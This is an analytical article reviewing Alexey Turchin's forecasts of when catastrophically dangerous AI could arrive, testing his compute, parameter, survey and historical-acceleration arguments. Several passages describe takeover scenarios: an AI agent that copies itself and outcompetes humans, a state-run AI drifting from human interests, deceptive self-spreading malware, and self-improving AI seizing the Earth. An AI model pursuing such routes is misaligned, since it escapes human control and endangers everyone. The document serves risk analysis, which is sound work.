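# Alexey Turchin's dated forecasts of AGI and AI catastrophe

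## Turchin's work and what his dates refer to

Alexey Turchin is a Russian writer on global catastrophic risks, which are events that could end civilisation or kill everyone. He is also a transhumanist who wants technology to extend human life and abilities. His papers list his affiliation as the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, and he posts as turchin and avturchin on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI. Since 2008 he has written books, papers, slides and comments about how humanity might end, and in many of them he gives a year for the arrival of AI that could cause this.

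Turchin's dates are easy to misread. He often dates something short of human-level AI, and often gives the year by which it has a 5 or 10 per cent chance of existing. Most forecasters would give the year by which it has a 50 per cent chance.

### Books and papers

Turchin's (2008) book, *Structure of the global catastrophe: Risks of human extinction in the XXI century*, includes a short text by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), *Parenthetical Word*. AI was one concern among many at the time. In *A map typology of human extinction risks*, Turchin recalls taking the Russian manuscript to a geologist, an old family friend, for review. They discussed whether a hypothetical probe that melted its way down to the Earth's core could set off a catastrophic release of gas.

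In *Futurology. XXI Century* (2012), Mikhail Batin and Turchin described the future as a choice between physical immortality and global catastrophe, which they thought humanity might make within the century. They wanted to push readers to work for the better outcome. Turchin's later work also combines forecasting with campaigning, which helps explain why he cares more about when a danger could begin than about when it is most likely.

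A century is too coarse a unit for planning, and Turchin's later papers were more specific. He wrote several of them with David Denkenberger, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) proposed a colour code for threats to humanity, modelled on the Torino scale for asteroids. The six colours mainly reflect the probability of each catastrophe over the next century, with adjustments for severity and other factors. They rated asteroids green, natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and full-scale nuclear war orange, and AI red. They used colours partly because they thought numerical probabilities for existential risks were ambiguous and left out some aspects of the danger. The same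 caution applies to the percentages in Turchin's own forecasts.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger identified several dozen ways AI could cause a catastrophe and sorted them by how capable the AI is at the time and by who or what is responsible. Their outline moves from narrow AI (systems good at one kind of task) to "young AI", which is somewhat above human level and has started to improve itself, and then to "mature AI", which has taken over the Earth. They treated exact timing as outside the paper's scope and adopted the results of a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, from which they took a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. Well before that, they expected a "robotic brain", a system with some command of language and other abilities that might run a self-driving car, a military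 drone or a home robot. They thought this more limited system could appear as early as 2024.

The main source for Turchin's dates is Turchin (2021), *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*. It revises an article that the journal *Futures* published in 2019 under a milder title, and restores the dates that reviewers had advised him to remove. Its main claim is that Dangerous AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2030. He supports this with extrapolations from hardware and neural networks, expert surveys, and some more speculative arguments about the course of history. Judging the claim first requires knowing what "Dangerous AI" covers and why the first 10 per cent matters.

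### What counts as Dangerous AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at about human level or above. Most forecasts in this field concern AGI, and they raise disputes about what "general" means and whether such a system would have to be conscious or have its own goals. Turchin avoids these disputes by forecasting dangerous AI, which he defines as AI able to cause or enable a global catastrophe, whether or not it is general. Such an AI need not be able to improve itself. It could also fail a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because it lacks some human trait that doesn't affect how much harm it can do.

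He describes several forms that it could take. One is the familiar independent agent, which understands the world well enough to act alone and win most conflicts with people. Such a system might copy itself in huge numbers and build an economy that outcompetes the human one. Another is a tool that greatly speeds up the creation of weapons of mass destruction. This AI could be benign and only answer questions, and still be dangerous in the hands of a reckless person.

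The remaining form is a state that uses an AI to plan its economy and military and to read its surveillance data. Such an AI has no need to escape, since its owners already supply it with hardware and money, and no need to invent weapons if the state puts existing ones under its control. Older writing on AI risk, in Turchin's account, assumed that a machine would have to escape its creators, gather resources and invent weapons through intelligence alone. Turchin worries that a state's AI could gradually diverge from human interests. He finds this route plausible because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or a sudden revolt.

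The definition is useful for thinking about risk because a catastrophe does the same harm whether or not the AI that caused it was "general". But it makes the forecasts harder to assess. Dangerous AI arrives when any one of these forms does, so its probability by a given year must be at least as high as that of the most likely form. The definition also refers to an ability rather than an event, so if no catastrophe has happened by 2030, observers could still disagree about whether AI able to cause one exists.

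The survey that Turchin relies on asked about human-level AI, not AI that threatens humanity's existence. To use its dates, he assumes that human-level AI would be such a threat as soon as it appeared. He grants that it might take years to become dangerous, which would make the survey dates too early. The dates would be too late if narrow systems can be dangerous, and these two errors would not necessarily cancel out.

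### How danger could come before AGI

Turchin's case for the second possibility rests on what he calls the declining computational complexity of omnicide (killing everyone). He treats causing a catastrophe as a computational problem whose difficulty depends on the tools available. A would-be destroyer with primitive tools has to be extraordinarily clever, but as technology in general improves, more of the work is already done and less intelligence is enough.

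In Turchin's view, the ability of AI is rising while the ability needed to cause a catastrophe is falling. Danger begins when the two meet, and if they meet below human level, Dangerous AI comes before AGI. Turchin therefore disagrees with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. He reads both as holding that only a superintelligence could kill everyone.

As a concrete example of this, Turchin and Denkenberger in the classification paper consider malicious software that has some narrow AI in it and can adapt to different machines and trick people into installing it. The damage it could do depends less on how clever it is than on how many machines capable of hurting people are connected to networks. They expect that number to grow, so the same attack would do more harm the later it came. They also say that methods for controlling a superintelligent AI would probably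 not work here, because narrow systems depend mainly on the humans who use them.

The idea seems right, but it doesn't provide a date. To estimate one, we would need to know how quickly the requirement is falling, which depends partly on defences. Better technology also helps people detect attacks, treat the sick and secure their computers, and if protection improves faster than the means of attack, the requirement could level off or even rise. Cheaper tools may also make it possible to kill very many people long before they make it possible to kill everybody. The argument is still a good reason not to assume that the danger starts only when AGI arrives.

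### Planning by the earliest date

A median arrival date is the date by which a forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Turchin prefers to use the "earliest" arrival date, when the probability that AI has arrived reaches some low threshold. "Earliest" is slightly misleading, since there is a smaller chance that AI will arrive before then.

Turchin explains the preference by comparing AI to a bridge. People responsible for a bridge want to know the earliest time it might collapse, not the average time, so that they can act before then. He argues that half of the possible bad outcomes with AI fall before the median date, so researchers who aim to finish their work on AI safety by then will be too late in 50 per cent of cases. He assumes that being too late means death, though he adds that a superintelligence without human values might not kill people, since it would gain little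 from doing so.

To choose a probability threshold for his date, Turchin starts from Kent's (2004) argument that even the smallest risk of a global catastrophe is unacceptable. Taken literally, this argument gives no usable date. Turchin reads the survey as implying that the chance of AGI grows by about 1.25 percentage points a year, or roughly 0.003 per cent for AGI arriving tomorrow. That is already too high by Kent's standard, and nobody can do much about AGI that arrives tomorrow. He therefore uses a cumulative probability of 5 per cent, which the survey's numbers put in 2022. (He notes that the estimate needs updating, since AGI had not appeared in 2021.) Elsewhere in the same paper the threshold is 10 per cent, and in the preface it is the "first few per cents". He proposes these numbers without deriving them. At 1.25 points a year, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 per cent makes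 the date four years later.

The core of the argument is sound. When a mistake would be fatal, the early part of the distribution deserves much more attention than its small probability suggests, and a safety plan that works only if AI arrives on schedule is a bad plan. Turchin also makes a fair comparison with nuclear war. He cites an estimate that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is about 1 per cent a year, and concludes that AI calls for prevention on a comparable scale, especially since its yearly probability is rising while the nuclear one is assumed to be constant.

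The 50 per cent figure is weaker than it looks, however, because it depends on preparation being worthless until it is complete. Half-finished safety research may still be worth something, and people who plan around the median can do the most urgent work first. Even planning for the 10 per cent date would leave a 10 per cent chance of being late.

The bridge comparison also leaves out the downside of acting early. The disruption from closing a bridge for inspection is fairly well known, but acting as though AI could arrive within five years may mean giving up work that would be useful in fifteen. Turchin concedes that rushed action can get in the way of slower efforts that offer the best overall chance of survival. His example is a hasty attempt to ban AI, which he expects would fail and would damage long-term work on AI safety. He separates a near term of up to five years from a medium term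 of five to fifteen. If AGI arrives in the near term, there is little or no time to create a complete theory of AI safety and get people to use it, so other measures have to take its place. Those measures may be the wrong choice if AGI turns out to be fifteen years away.

His general writing on prevention offers criteria for weighing this. In an earlier post on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to humanity, Turchin (2019) introduced his "Plan A, Plan B" scheme, in which Plan A aims to prevent a catastrophe and Plan B to survive it. He proposed judging each measure by its probability of success, its chances of being ready in time, its opportunity cost and the risk it creates. An earliest arrival date for AI bears mostly on whether a measure will be ready in time. By these criteria, no single probability threshold suits every measure. A cheap measure that does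 no harm if AI comes late is worth taking at a 1 per cent probability of early arrival, while a drastic one might need far more than 10 per cent.

AGI forecasts also have less evidence behind them than engineering estimates. Engineers can estimate when a bridge might fail from tests and the record of other bridges, but there is no record of past AGIs, and surveys are least informative about the early tail of a forecast. Turchin anticipates the objection that the low percentages in a survey are noise. He answers that discarding them would be arbitrary and that it is more prudent to take them at face value. This is a defensible rule for safety planning, but it isn't much help in estimating when AI will arrive, because prudence can justify acting on a number without being evidence that the number is accurate.

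Readers also can't infer much about the rest of the distribution from the date of a low threshold. In the survey that Turchin uses, the probability of AGI reaches 5 per cent in 2022, and the median date is 2061. But Turchin writes that the probability most likely grows exponentially, at least at first. If it was 5 per cent in 2022 and doubled every two years, it would pass 50 per cent before 2029. Two people could therefore agree on Turchin's earliest date and differ by more than thirty years on the median date.

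Turchin gives a 10 per cent chance that Dangerous AI will arrive by 2030, and he reminds readers that this earliest date is not a prediction of when AI will arrive. If his estimate is well judged, there is a 90 per cent chance that Dangerous AI will not arrive by then, so its absence would count only slightly against him. If it did arrive by then, he would deserve less credit than a forecaster who had given it 50 per cent.

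## Forecasts from computing power and neural network trends

Much of the support for Turchin's 10 per cent comes from extrapolation. He takes a quantity that is growing, such as computing power or the size of neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers), and estimates when machines will have as much of it as a human brain. To do this, he must guess how fast the quantity will grow and how much of it is enough. He made these forecasts between 2018 and 2021, and most of the dates have now passed.

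### Computing power

Turchin begins with the number of operations a second that a computer would need to match the brain. He cites Katja Grace, lead author of the survey he uses, who gives a range of estimates from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵, with a median of roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He thinks it is unsafe to plan by the median, so he proposes using the lowest tenth of the estimates and settles on 10¹⁶. That is the bottom of Grace's range for the median, so his own rule probably calls for a lower number. A lower number would not change his conclusion, because computers had already passed 10¹⁶. The American supercomputer Summit could do 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁸ of the kind that neural networks use.

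He also expected available computing power to keep growing quickly. Falling hardware prices alone would produce only slow growth. Grace found that prices fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which Turchin took to imply AGI after 2035. But budgets were also growing, and companies were designing chips specifically for AI, so he relied on OpenAI's finding that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. He concluded that hardware no longer prevented a company like Google from building human-level AI, and that algorithms were now the main limit.

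This is a reasonable conclusion about running a human-level system, but training one can take far more computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. A computer doing 10¹⁶ operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, while Summit, at its faster speed, would have needed about a year.

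Turchin recognized part of this problem, writing that even a correct model of a human mind would need a long education and that very large networks might cost too much to train. He also discussed a calculation by the writer Gwern, who thought that a human-level language model might need about 2.2 million times more computation than the models of 2020. If computation kept doubling every 3.4 months, that would take until 2027, which Gwern himself found a little unlikely. Turchin objected that this much computation would cost more than a trillion dollars at then-current prices and would become affordable only in the 2030s, as prices fell. This objection is hard to reconcile with his statement, a few pages earlier, that hardware was not a constraint.

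Training computation has also grown more slowly since then. Doubling every 3.5 months is about elevenfold growth a year, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth at around fourfold. At that rate, Gwern's calculation gives a date of about 2031.

Limits on spending may soon slow this growth further. Turchin argued that spending on AI hardware could still grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware of all kinds. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is now approaching a trillion dollars a year, so much of the increase he thought possible has already happened. The leading companies have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and once the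 leading companies hold most of the supply, they can't grow much faster than that. Turchin was right that algorithms mattered, but wrong to think that hardware was no longer a limit.

### Parameters and synapses

Turchin's most specific forecast concerns parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. He treats a parameter as roughly equivalent to a synapse, a connection between two neurons. An adult brain has 100 to 500 trillion synapses, so he estimates when a network will have 100 trillion parameters.

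His series for language models starts with a network of 3.5 million parameters that Andrej Karpathy used in 2015 to generate grammatical text. GPT-1 had 110 million in June 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. Megatron-Turing, the largest, had 530 billion in October 2021. Turchin describes the GPT models as growing by two orders of magnitude a year, although his figures give about 47-fold annual growth. He thought GPT-3 was an outlier and assumed tenfold annual growth for language models in general. At that rate, growing from GPT-3's size to 100 trillion parameters, a 571-fold increase, would take 2.8 years, until early 2023. The same calculation from Megatron-Turing gives early 2024, and Turchin's own estimate is 2024.

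In the next section of the paper, he repeats the calculation with image-recognition networks, which had grown only 50 to 250 times in eight years, and gets the middle of the 2030s. This date depends on starting from the largest network, which had 14 billion parameters and was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. The next largest had 2.4 billion parameters, and starting from it gives a date in the 2040s.

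| Series | Growth a year | Reaches 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-3, at Turchin's rate | 10 times | early 2023 |
| From Megatron-Turing, at Turchin's rate | 10 times | early 2024 |
| GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing, continued | 2.2 times | mid-2028 |
| Largest image networks, continued | 2.0 times | 2034 |
| Second-largest image network, continued | 1.6 times | 2044 |

Turchin preferred the early date, partly because Cerebras and Microsoft had said in 2020 that they could train networks of up to 100 trillion parameters. He also cited rumours that GPT-4 would be that large. Picking the fastest series made sense because he was looking for the earliest plausible date. But the choice of series changes the date by ten or twenty years, and the most recent pair of language models on his list gave a date of 2028.

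The 2024 date was wrong by a wide margin. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 3 per cent of Turchin's target. Moonshot described it as the largest model with downloadable weights, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Larger models may exist. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), reported that Musk had announced models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters in training, and that Grok 5 was still unreleased in December. Other leading companies keep their models' sizes secret. Alan Thompson, who publishes estimates of them, warns that a model he lists at 2 trillion could have anywhere from 1 to 3 trillion, but an error of that size wouldn't close a 36-fold gap.

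From Megatron-Turing to Kimi K3, the largest published parameter counts grew by only about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, they would reach 100 trillion in about 2036, close to the date that Turchin estimated from image networks but set aside.

The slowdown happened partly because developers found better uses for their computation. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) recounts how DeepMind's Chinchilla project showed that a smaller model trained on much more data could match a larger one for the same computation. After that, developers had less reason to add parameters for their own sake.

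AI models still gained at least some of the capability that Turchin expected from size. Moonshot says Kimi K3 performs nearly as well as Fable, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists a "50% horizon" of about 12 hours for another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, meaning it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people that long. Turchin also thought that a GPT model could not be AGI by itself but was close to it, and that developers could extend it with vision and more memory. Kimi K3 has built-in vision and can work with a million tokens (pieces of words) at once.

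Turchin was therefore closer about what language models would become than about how large they would be. This doesn't vindicate his method, because he greatly overestimated both the size that capable models would need and the speed at which networks would grow, and the two errors partly cancelled out. A few trillion parameters turned out to be enough for very capable models, and at tenfold growth a year, networks would have reached Kimi K3's size in the middle of 2022.

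### The exchange with Cotra

Turchin had used an even faster rate in a 2020 comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of the report, *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052.

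Writing as avturchin, he argued, as he usually did, for using the date by which the probability reaches 10 per cent instead of the median date. He also said that her model contradicted a "naive model of GPT growth". He said the number of parameters had been growing by two orders of magnitude a year and, if this continued, could reach the human level of 100 trillion in two years.

Cotra agreed that the full distribution was valuable, but considered medians important too, and put her own 10 per cent date between 2031 and 2036. On the second point, she didn't dispute the growth rate but questioned whether a brain-sized GPT model would be transformative. In her framework, someone who believes this should put a lot of weight on the "short horizon" hypothesis, that a brain-sized network can learn what it needs from tasks with almost immediate feedback, such as predicting the next word. A network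 that had to learn from tasks with slower feedback, such as running a business, would need far more computation for each round of feedback.

Cotra thought the short horizon hypothesis was plausible but not highly probable, and saw no clear evidence for it in the GPT-3 results. Her best guess gave a combined probability of 25 per cent to this hypothesis and another, that training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. Under more aggressive assumptions, she gave the two a combined 50 per cent.

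The growth forecast failed quickly. The two years from the comment ended in 2022, and in late 2021 the largest language model on Turchin's list still had fewer than 1 trillion parameters. Cotra's objection is harder to assess because it concerned a brain-sized GPT, which nobody has released.

Her dates did not hold up well either. The report's page lists a later post, from August 2022, about her timeline shortening from 2050 to 2040. A comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* discusses whether she had misjudged the rate of algorithmic progress. If she underestimated it, training would need less computation than she expected, and transformative AI would come sooner. That would fit Turchin's view that algorithms were the main limit, but it would also be a reason to distrust any forecast based on a fixed number of parameters, including his.

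### Training data

Another of Turchin's targets is a "human dataset", everything that a child experiences in 12 years. He puts this at about 100,000 hours of video, or 10 billion images at 30 frames a second. This counts every hour, including sleep, and he notes that many of the images would be nearly identical. He compares the total with a 2017 finding by Sun and colleagues that each tenfold increase in training images improved performance by about the same amount. He extends that trend to near-perfect performance at 100 billion images. He calls the two figures surprisingly similar, although the second is ten times the first.

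The largest set in that research had about 375 million images. Turchin assumed that image datasets would double every eight months. At that rate, five doublings would bring them to human size in 2021 or 2022, and they would reach 100 billion images about two years later.

This forecast of dataset size was much more accurate than the one about parameters. In February 2025, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described a dataset of 100 billion images paired with text. The largest previous datasets had levelled off at around 10 billion. So the human-sized dataset arrived at most about three years late, and the larger one a year or two late.

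Training on 100 billion examples did not produce near-perfect performance. Wang and colleagues trained the same models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion examples, and found no significant difference between 10 and 100 billion on standard tests. Their largest model, which was not trained on the examples in ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition, reduced its error rate on that test only from 25.6 to 24.9 per cent. The extra data mostly helped with things that are rare on the web. For example, a smaller model's accuracy in identifying where in the world photographs of household life came from rose from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent.

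The experiment is a limited test of Turchin's claim because every model went through the same total number of examples, so those with less data saw each image more often. The comparison therefore measures the value of more varied data, and larger models with longer training might gain more from it. But Turchin assumed that each tenfold increase in data would bring the same improvement, and this one brought almost none on the standard tests.

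### Test scores

Turchin also wrote that many measures of neural network performance had doubled every year since 2012, and that in some important areas human level was 5 to 10 doublings away. Near-human performance was therefore possible as early as 2023. Counting from 2018, ten doublings would take until 2028, so 2023 is the early end of the range. He doesn't specify which abilities were 5 doublings away and which were 10.

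Image recognition was his best example, since networks had matched the human error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet in 2015. But he gives the error rate for 2017 as 1.5 per cent in one place and 3.8 per cent in another. He also points out that nobody set a new record between early 2020 and late 2021.

He estimated that machines would need six more years, until 2023, to match professional translators. Translation quality is usually measured by the BLEU score, which counts how many words and phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. The best English-to-French score rose from 37 in 2014 to 41 in 2017, and he puts professional translators above 50. At that rate, about 1.3 points a year, the score would pass 50 slightly later, around the start of 2024.

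In the 2021 update, Turchin reports a score of 46, which is about what the line from 2014 to 2017 gives when extended to 2021. Progress in reading comprehension was less regular. Scores on a Stanford question-answering test rose by 5 points between 2016 and 2017, but by only 6 points over the next four years, reaching 90.9, compared with a human average of 93.

The translation trend was sound for as long as his own figures follow it, but the target, a BLEU score of 50, is weaker. A fluent and accurate translation can score low because its wording differs from the reference, and a system can gain points by imitating the reference more closely without understanding the text any better. A machine might therefore reach 50 on schedule and still fall short of a professional, or already be as good as one at 45.

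### The robotic brain

Turchin's remaining forecast is for a "robotic brain" that would understand spoken commands in context, build a model of its surroundings from its senses, and control a walking body. His version of the Turing test for it is whether it can make breakfast. It might be unconscious and bad at philosophy, but he calls it "basically" AGI built from known algorithms. He thought that language models had supplied the first of these abilities by 2021 and that the path to the complete system over the next five years was "pretty straightforward", which implies a date of about 2026.

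He expected such a machine to work with people on improving AI, and thought AI that could improve itself without human help was about ten years away. He also thought developers would have to refine the robotic brain by hand before it could imitate people reliably, and that getting from slightly below human level to above it might take years.

Turchin thought the self-driving car was the most direct route to AGI. A car has to act in real time in the real world, and there is a large market for one that drives itself. He thought that "level 5" driving, which means driving without human help anywhere a person could drive, was probably as hard as AGI, because the car would have to understand street signs, police officers and instructions from its passengers.

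Self-driving cars have made some progress on this. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that the investor Cathie Wood took an unsupervised ride in a Tesla in June 2026. The ride shows that a car can complete one trip without a supervisor, but level 5 requires it to cope with any road and conditions a human driver could. If Turchin is right that level 5 is as hard as AGI, a driverless service in selected areas could succeed long before a robotic brain exists.

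Turchin gives less evidence for his breakfast test forecast than for his others. He had a series of past values to extend for translation and parameters, but he gives none for handling eggs or finding a pan in an unfamiliar kitchen. He based the date on his judgement that the necessary algorithms already existed and that engineers only had to combine and adjust them. Language models have improved enormously since 2021, but they learn mostly from text, and there is far less recorded data of robots handling objects.

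## Forecasts from surveys, historical acceleration and the doomsday argument

Turchin bases his other arguments for a date before 2030 on surveys of experts, the history of the atomic bomb, the pace of world history, the number of AI researchers and his own position in time. These arguments don't depend on measuring computers or networks.

### Expert surveys

Turchin reads the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues as implying that the chance of human-level AI rises by 1.25 percentage points a year, counting from 2017. At that rate, the chance is 6.25 per cent before 2022 and 12.5 per cent before 2027. For 2030 he gives both "almost 15 percent" and about 16 per cent. The higher figure is right, since thirteen years at 1.25 points a year comes to 16.25 per cent.

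On this reading, the probability reaches 10 per cent in 2025, earlier than the date he defends. But he doesn't adjust the numbers for the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2021. If we remove the 6.25 percentage points for the years through 2021 and rescale the rest, the chance of arrival between 2022 and the end of 2029 is 10.7 per cent, close to his headline figure.

He compares this survey with several others. A 2007 poll by Klein had a median between 2030 and 2050, with 7 per cent before 2020. Baum and Goertzel's 2009 poll gave 10 per cent by 2020 and 50 per cent by 2045, and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll had a median of 2050. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave 25 per cent before 2031 and 50 per cent by 2045 when Turchin checked it in 2021.

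Turchin calls these results consistent, and the medians are fairly close. The results agree less on the early part of the forecast, which matters more for his purpose. The Grace survey, updated in the same way, gives about 12 per cent before 2031, half the Metaculus figure. He also saw a slight drift towards later medians, and suggested that experts were reacting to AI's failure to appear in the 2010s. That explanation seems at odds with the rest of his paper, which treats the 2010s as the decade when progress accelerated.

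### The nuclear analogy

Turchin also compares AI with the nuclear arms race. Scientists discovered radioactivity in 1896 and studied it for four decades with little money. They found in 1938 that uranium could split, Einstein and others wrote to President Roosevelt about it in 1939, and the United States had a bomb six years later. Turchin matches the 1938 discovery with the start of the deep learning revolution in 2012, when large neural networks began to outperform other kinds of AI. He calls 2017 "the new 1939" because the major powers had started to compete over AI. Vladimir Putin said that year that whoever created it would rule the world.

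According to Turchin, turning an idea into a weapon takes four to six years once an arms race is driving the work. He therefore expected "military-grade AI" in the early 2020s, including systems for espionage, army planning and military robots, as well as general AI that might set off a "chain reaction" of self-improvement.

The more modest part of this forecast partly came true. Armies in Ukraine used drones that could steer themselves at the end of an attack, and Israel used software that proposed targets in Gaza. People still planned and ran these wars, and no chain reaction of self-improvement followed. In a 2026 comment, avturchin described a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI as "emergent uncontrolled self-improvement". Even if he is right, it came several years later than the analogy implied.

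The analogy also uses the wrong end point for Dangerous AI, since the bomb of 1945 could not cause a global catastrophe. Turchin writes that a catastrophic nuclear war became a real possibility only after 10 to 20 years, and he counts 23 years from Einstein's letter to the Cuban missile crisis. Counting the same intervals from 2017 gives a date between 2027 and 2040. The two histories had already moved at different speeds, since the nuclear arms race began one year after the discovery of fission, while the AI arms race began five years after the start of deep learning.

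### The acceleration of history

Several writers have described history as a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper until it becomes vertical. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. A hyperbolic curve also reaches infinity at a finite date, which an exponential curve never does. Turchin treats this date as the technological singularity, which he equates with the arrival of AGI.

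Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. If N is the population and t is the year, their result was approximately:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)

In the formula, the population doubles each time half the remaining years pass, and becomes infinite when none remain. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The forecast assumed that population would keep growing as it had for two thousand years, and they were arguing for birth control to prevent that growth. Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

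The date has now passed. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, roughly 25 times the real number, but it was accurate for a long time. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, and according to *End of the world in 2026?* population fell behind only around 2000. Turchin says the formula stopped working as early as the 1960s. The two accounts are compatible because the growth rate peaked around then, decades before total population fell behind the prediction.

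The usual explanation for the curve is a feedback loop: more people produce more inventions, and the inventions let the Earth support more people. Turchin writes that the loop failed because humans can't reproduce fast enough, but that the total is still growing very quickly if we count computers as well as people. This might be a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't support the 2026 date, which von Foerster and colleagues calculated from counts of people. Turchin doesn't fit a new curve to people and computers together.

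The Russian physicist Alexander Panov applied the same idea to turning points in history. In his rule, each gap between turning points is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. If the latest gap was g years, the next gaps are g/2.67, g/2.67² and so on. These infinitely many gaps add up to g/1.67 years, so the singularity comes that long after the latest turning point.

Panov dated the singularity to 2004, give or take 15 years. Turchin extrapolated from Panov's last two turning points, 1830 and 1950, and got 2021. He then tried two later turning points: 1991, near the end of the Cold War and the start of the internet boom, and 2012, for deep learning. Dividing the 21 years between them by 1.67 gives 12.6 years, and adding that to 2012 puts the singularity at 2024.6.

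On this version, revolutions were due around 2020 and 2023, another around the end of 2023, and infinitely many by the end of July 2024. Turchin noted that the Covid pandemic began in 2020, but he saw no other sign of a significant acceleration by late 2021. The spread of chatbots might count as the revolution of 2023, but the rest of the series didn't happen. The result depends on which events count. Moving the last turning point one year later delays the singularity by 1.6 years, and replacing 2012 with 2017, Turchin's "new 1939", would delay it to 2032.

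Turchin claims that all such projections converge around 2030, a date he gets by averaging updated dates of 2024 from Panov, 2036 from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and 2030 from the writer Vernor Vinge. The earliest and latest of these are twelve years apart, and Vinge's is the end of a range, since he said he would be surprised by any date before 2005 or after 2030.

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, found closer agreement when he fitted hyperbolic curves to Panov's list of turning points and to one used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории* (2018), he reported singularities at 2027 and 2029, close to von Foerster's date. But he interpreted them as the point after which global development would start to slow.

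Turchin reports this conclusion but still treats the 2020s as the possible start of a very dangerous period. He expects wars and other catastrophes in the years before the singularity, and compares civilisation to an object that falls into a black hole and breaks up before it reaches the centre. Extrapolating the curves can't settle the disagreement, because nothing real becomes infinite and any hyperbolic trend must break before its final date. The break could come from a catastrophe, a new technology or a slowdown. Population is the only one of these quantities that can be counted directly, and its growth slowed.

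Lists of turning points can also mislead because people know recent history in more detail. Compilers tend to pick events that are decades apart near the present and millions of years apart in the distant past. This can produce a hyperbola that ends close to the compiler's lifetime, even if the pace of change has not risen that much.

### The number of researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that AI still needs one crucial idea, which makes its arrival unpredictable. Turchin replies that the chance of finding the idea depends on how many people are looking. The number of students taking machine learning at major universities grew about tenfold between 2007 and 2017. Turchin calculates that at that rate of growth, a century of research at the old pace would take only 10 to 15 years. If research at a constant pace from 2012 would have produced AI by the end of the century, research growing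 at this rate would produce it between 2022 and 2027.

Turchin mistakenly gives the doubling time for researchers as about 2.2 years. Tenfold growth in a decade means doubling every 3.0 years. The correction makes little difference, since a century's worth of research would still take only about 14 years, until 2026. The choice of data matters more. He also reports that the number of AI papers grew ninefold between 1996 and 2017, doubling every 6.6 years. At that rate, the same work would take 23 years, until 2035.

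The probability of the result is also unclear. Turchin describes the end of the century as the "for sure" date in some polls. Compressing the schedule would then make AI nearly certain by 2027, far more than the 10 per cent he argues for. The experts in those polls presumably also expected their field to grow, in which case he counts some of the growth twice.

Turchin accepts that new ideas have diminishing returns, since nobody can read all the papers. He adds that researchers had known most of the ideas in deep learning since at least the 1990s but lacked the hardware to test them. If so, a shortage of people looking for ideas did not hold AI back.

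### The doomsday argument

Turchin's most speculative method uses little information beyond the date of writing. It comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott assumed that he was seeing the wall at a random moment in its existence. This implied a 75 per cent chance that at least a quarter of its life had passed and that it would therefore be gone by 1993; it fell in 1989.

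If something has lasted T years and the present is a random moment in its existence, the probability that it will end within another xT years is x/(1 + x). It therefore has an even chance of ending within another T years and a 95 per cent chance of ending within another 19T years. The doomsday argument applies this kind of reasoning to humanity.

Turchin applies it to AI research, which he dates from 1951, and assumes that the research ends when it succeeds. The field was 67 years old in 2018, so the formula gives an even chance of AI by 2085. For his preferred 10 per cent date, x is 1/9, which gives another 7.4 years, or 2025. Turchin doesn't make this calculation, and instead looks for reasons to move the even-chance date earlier.

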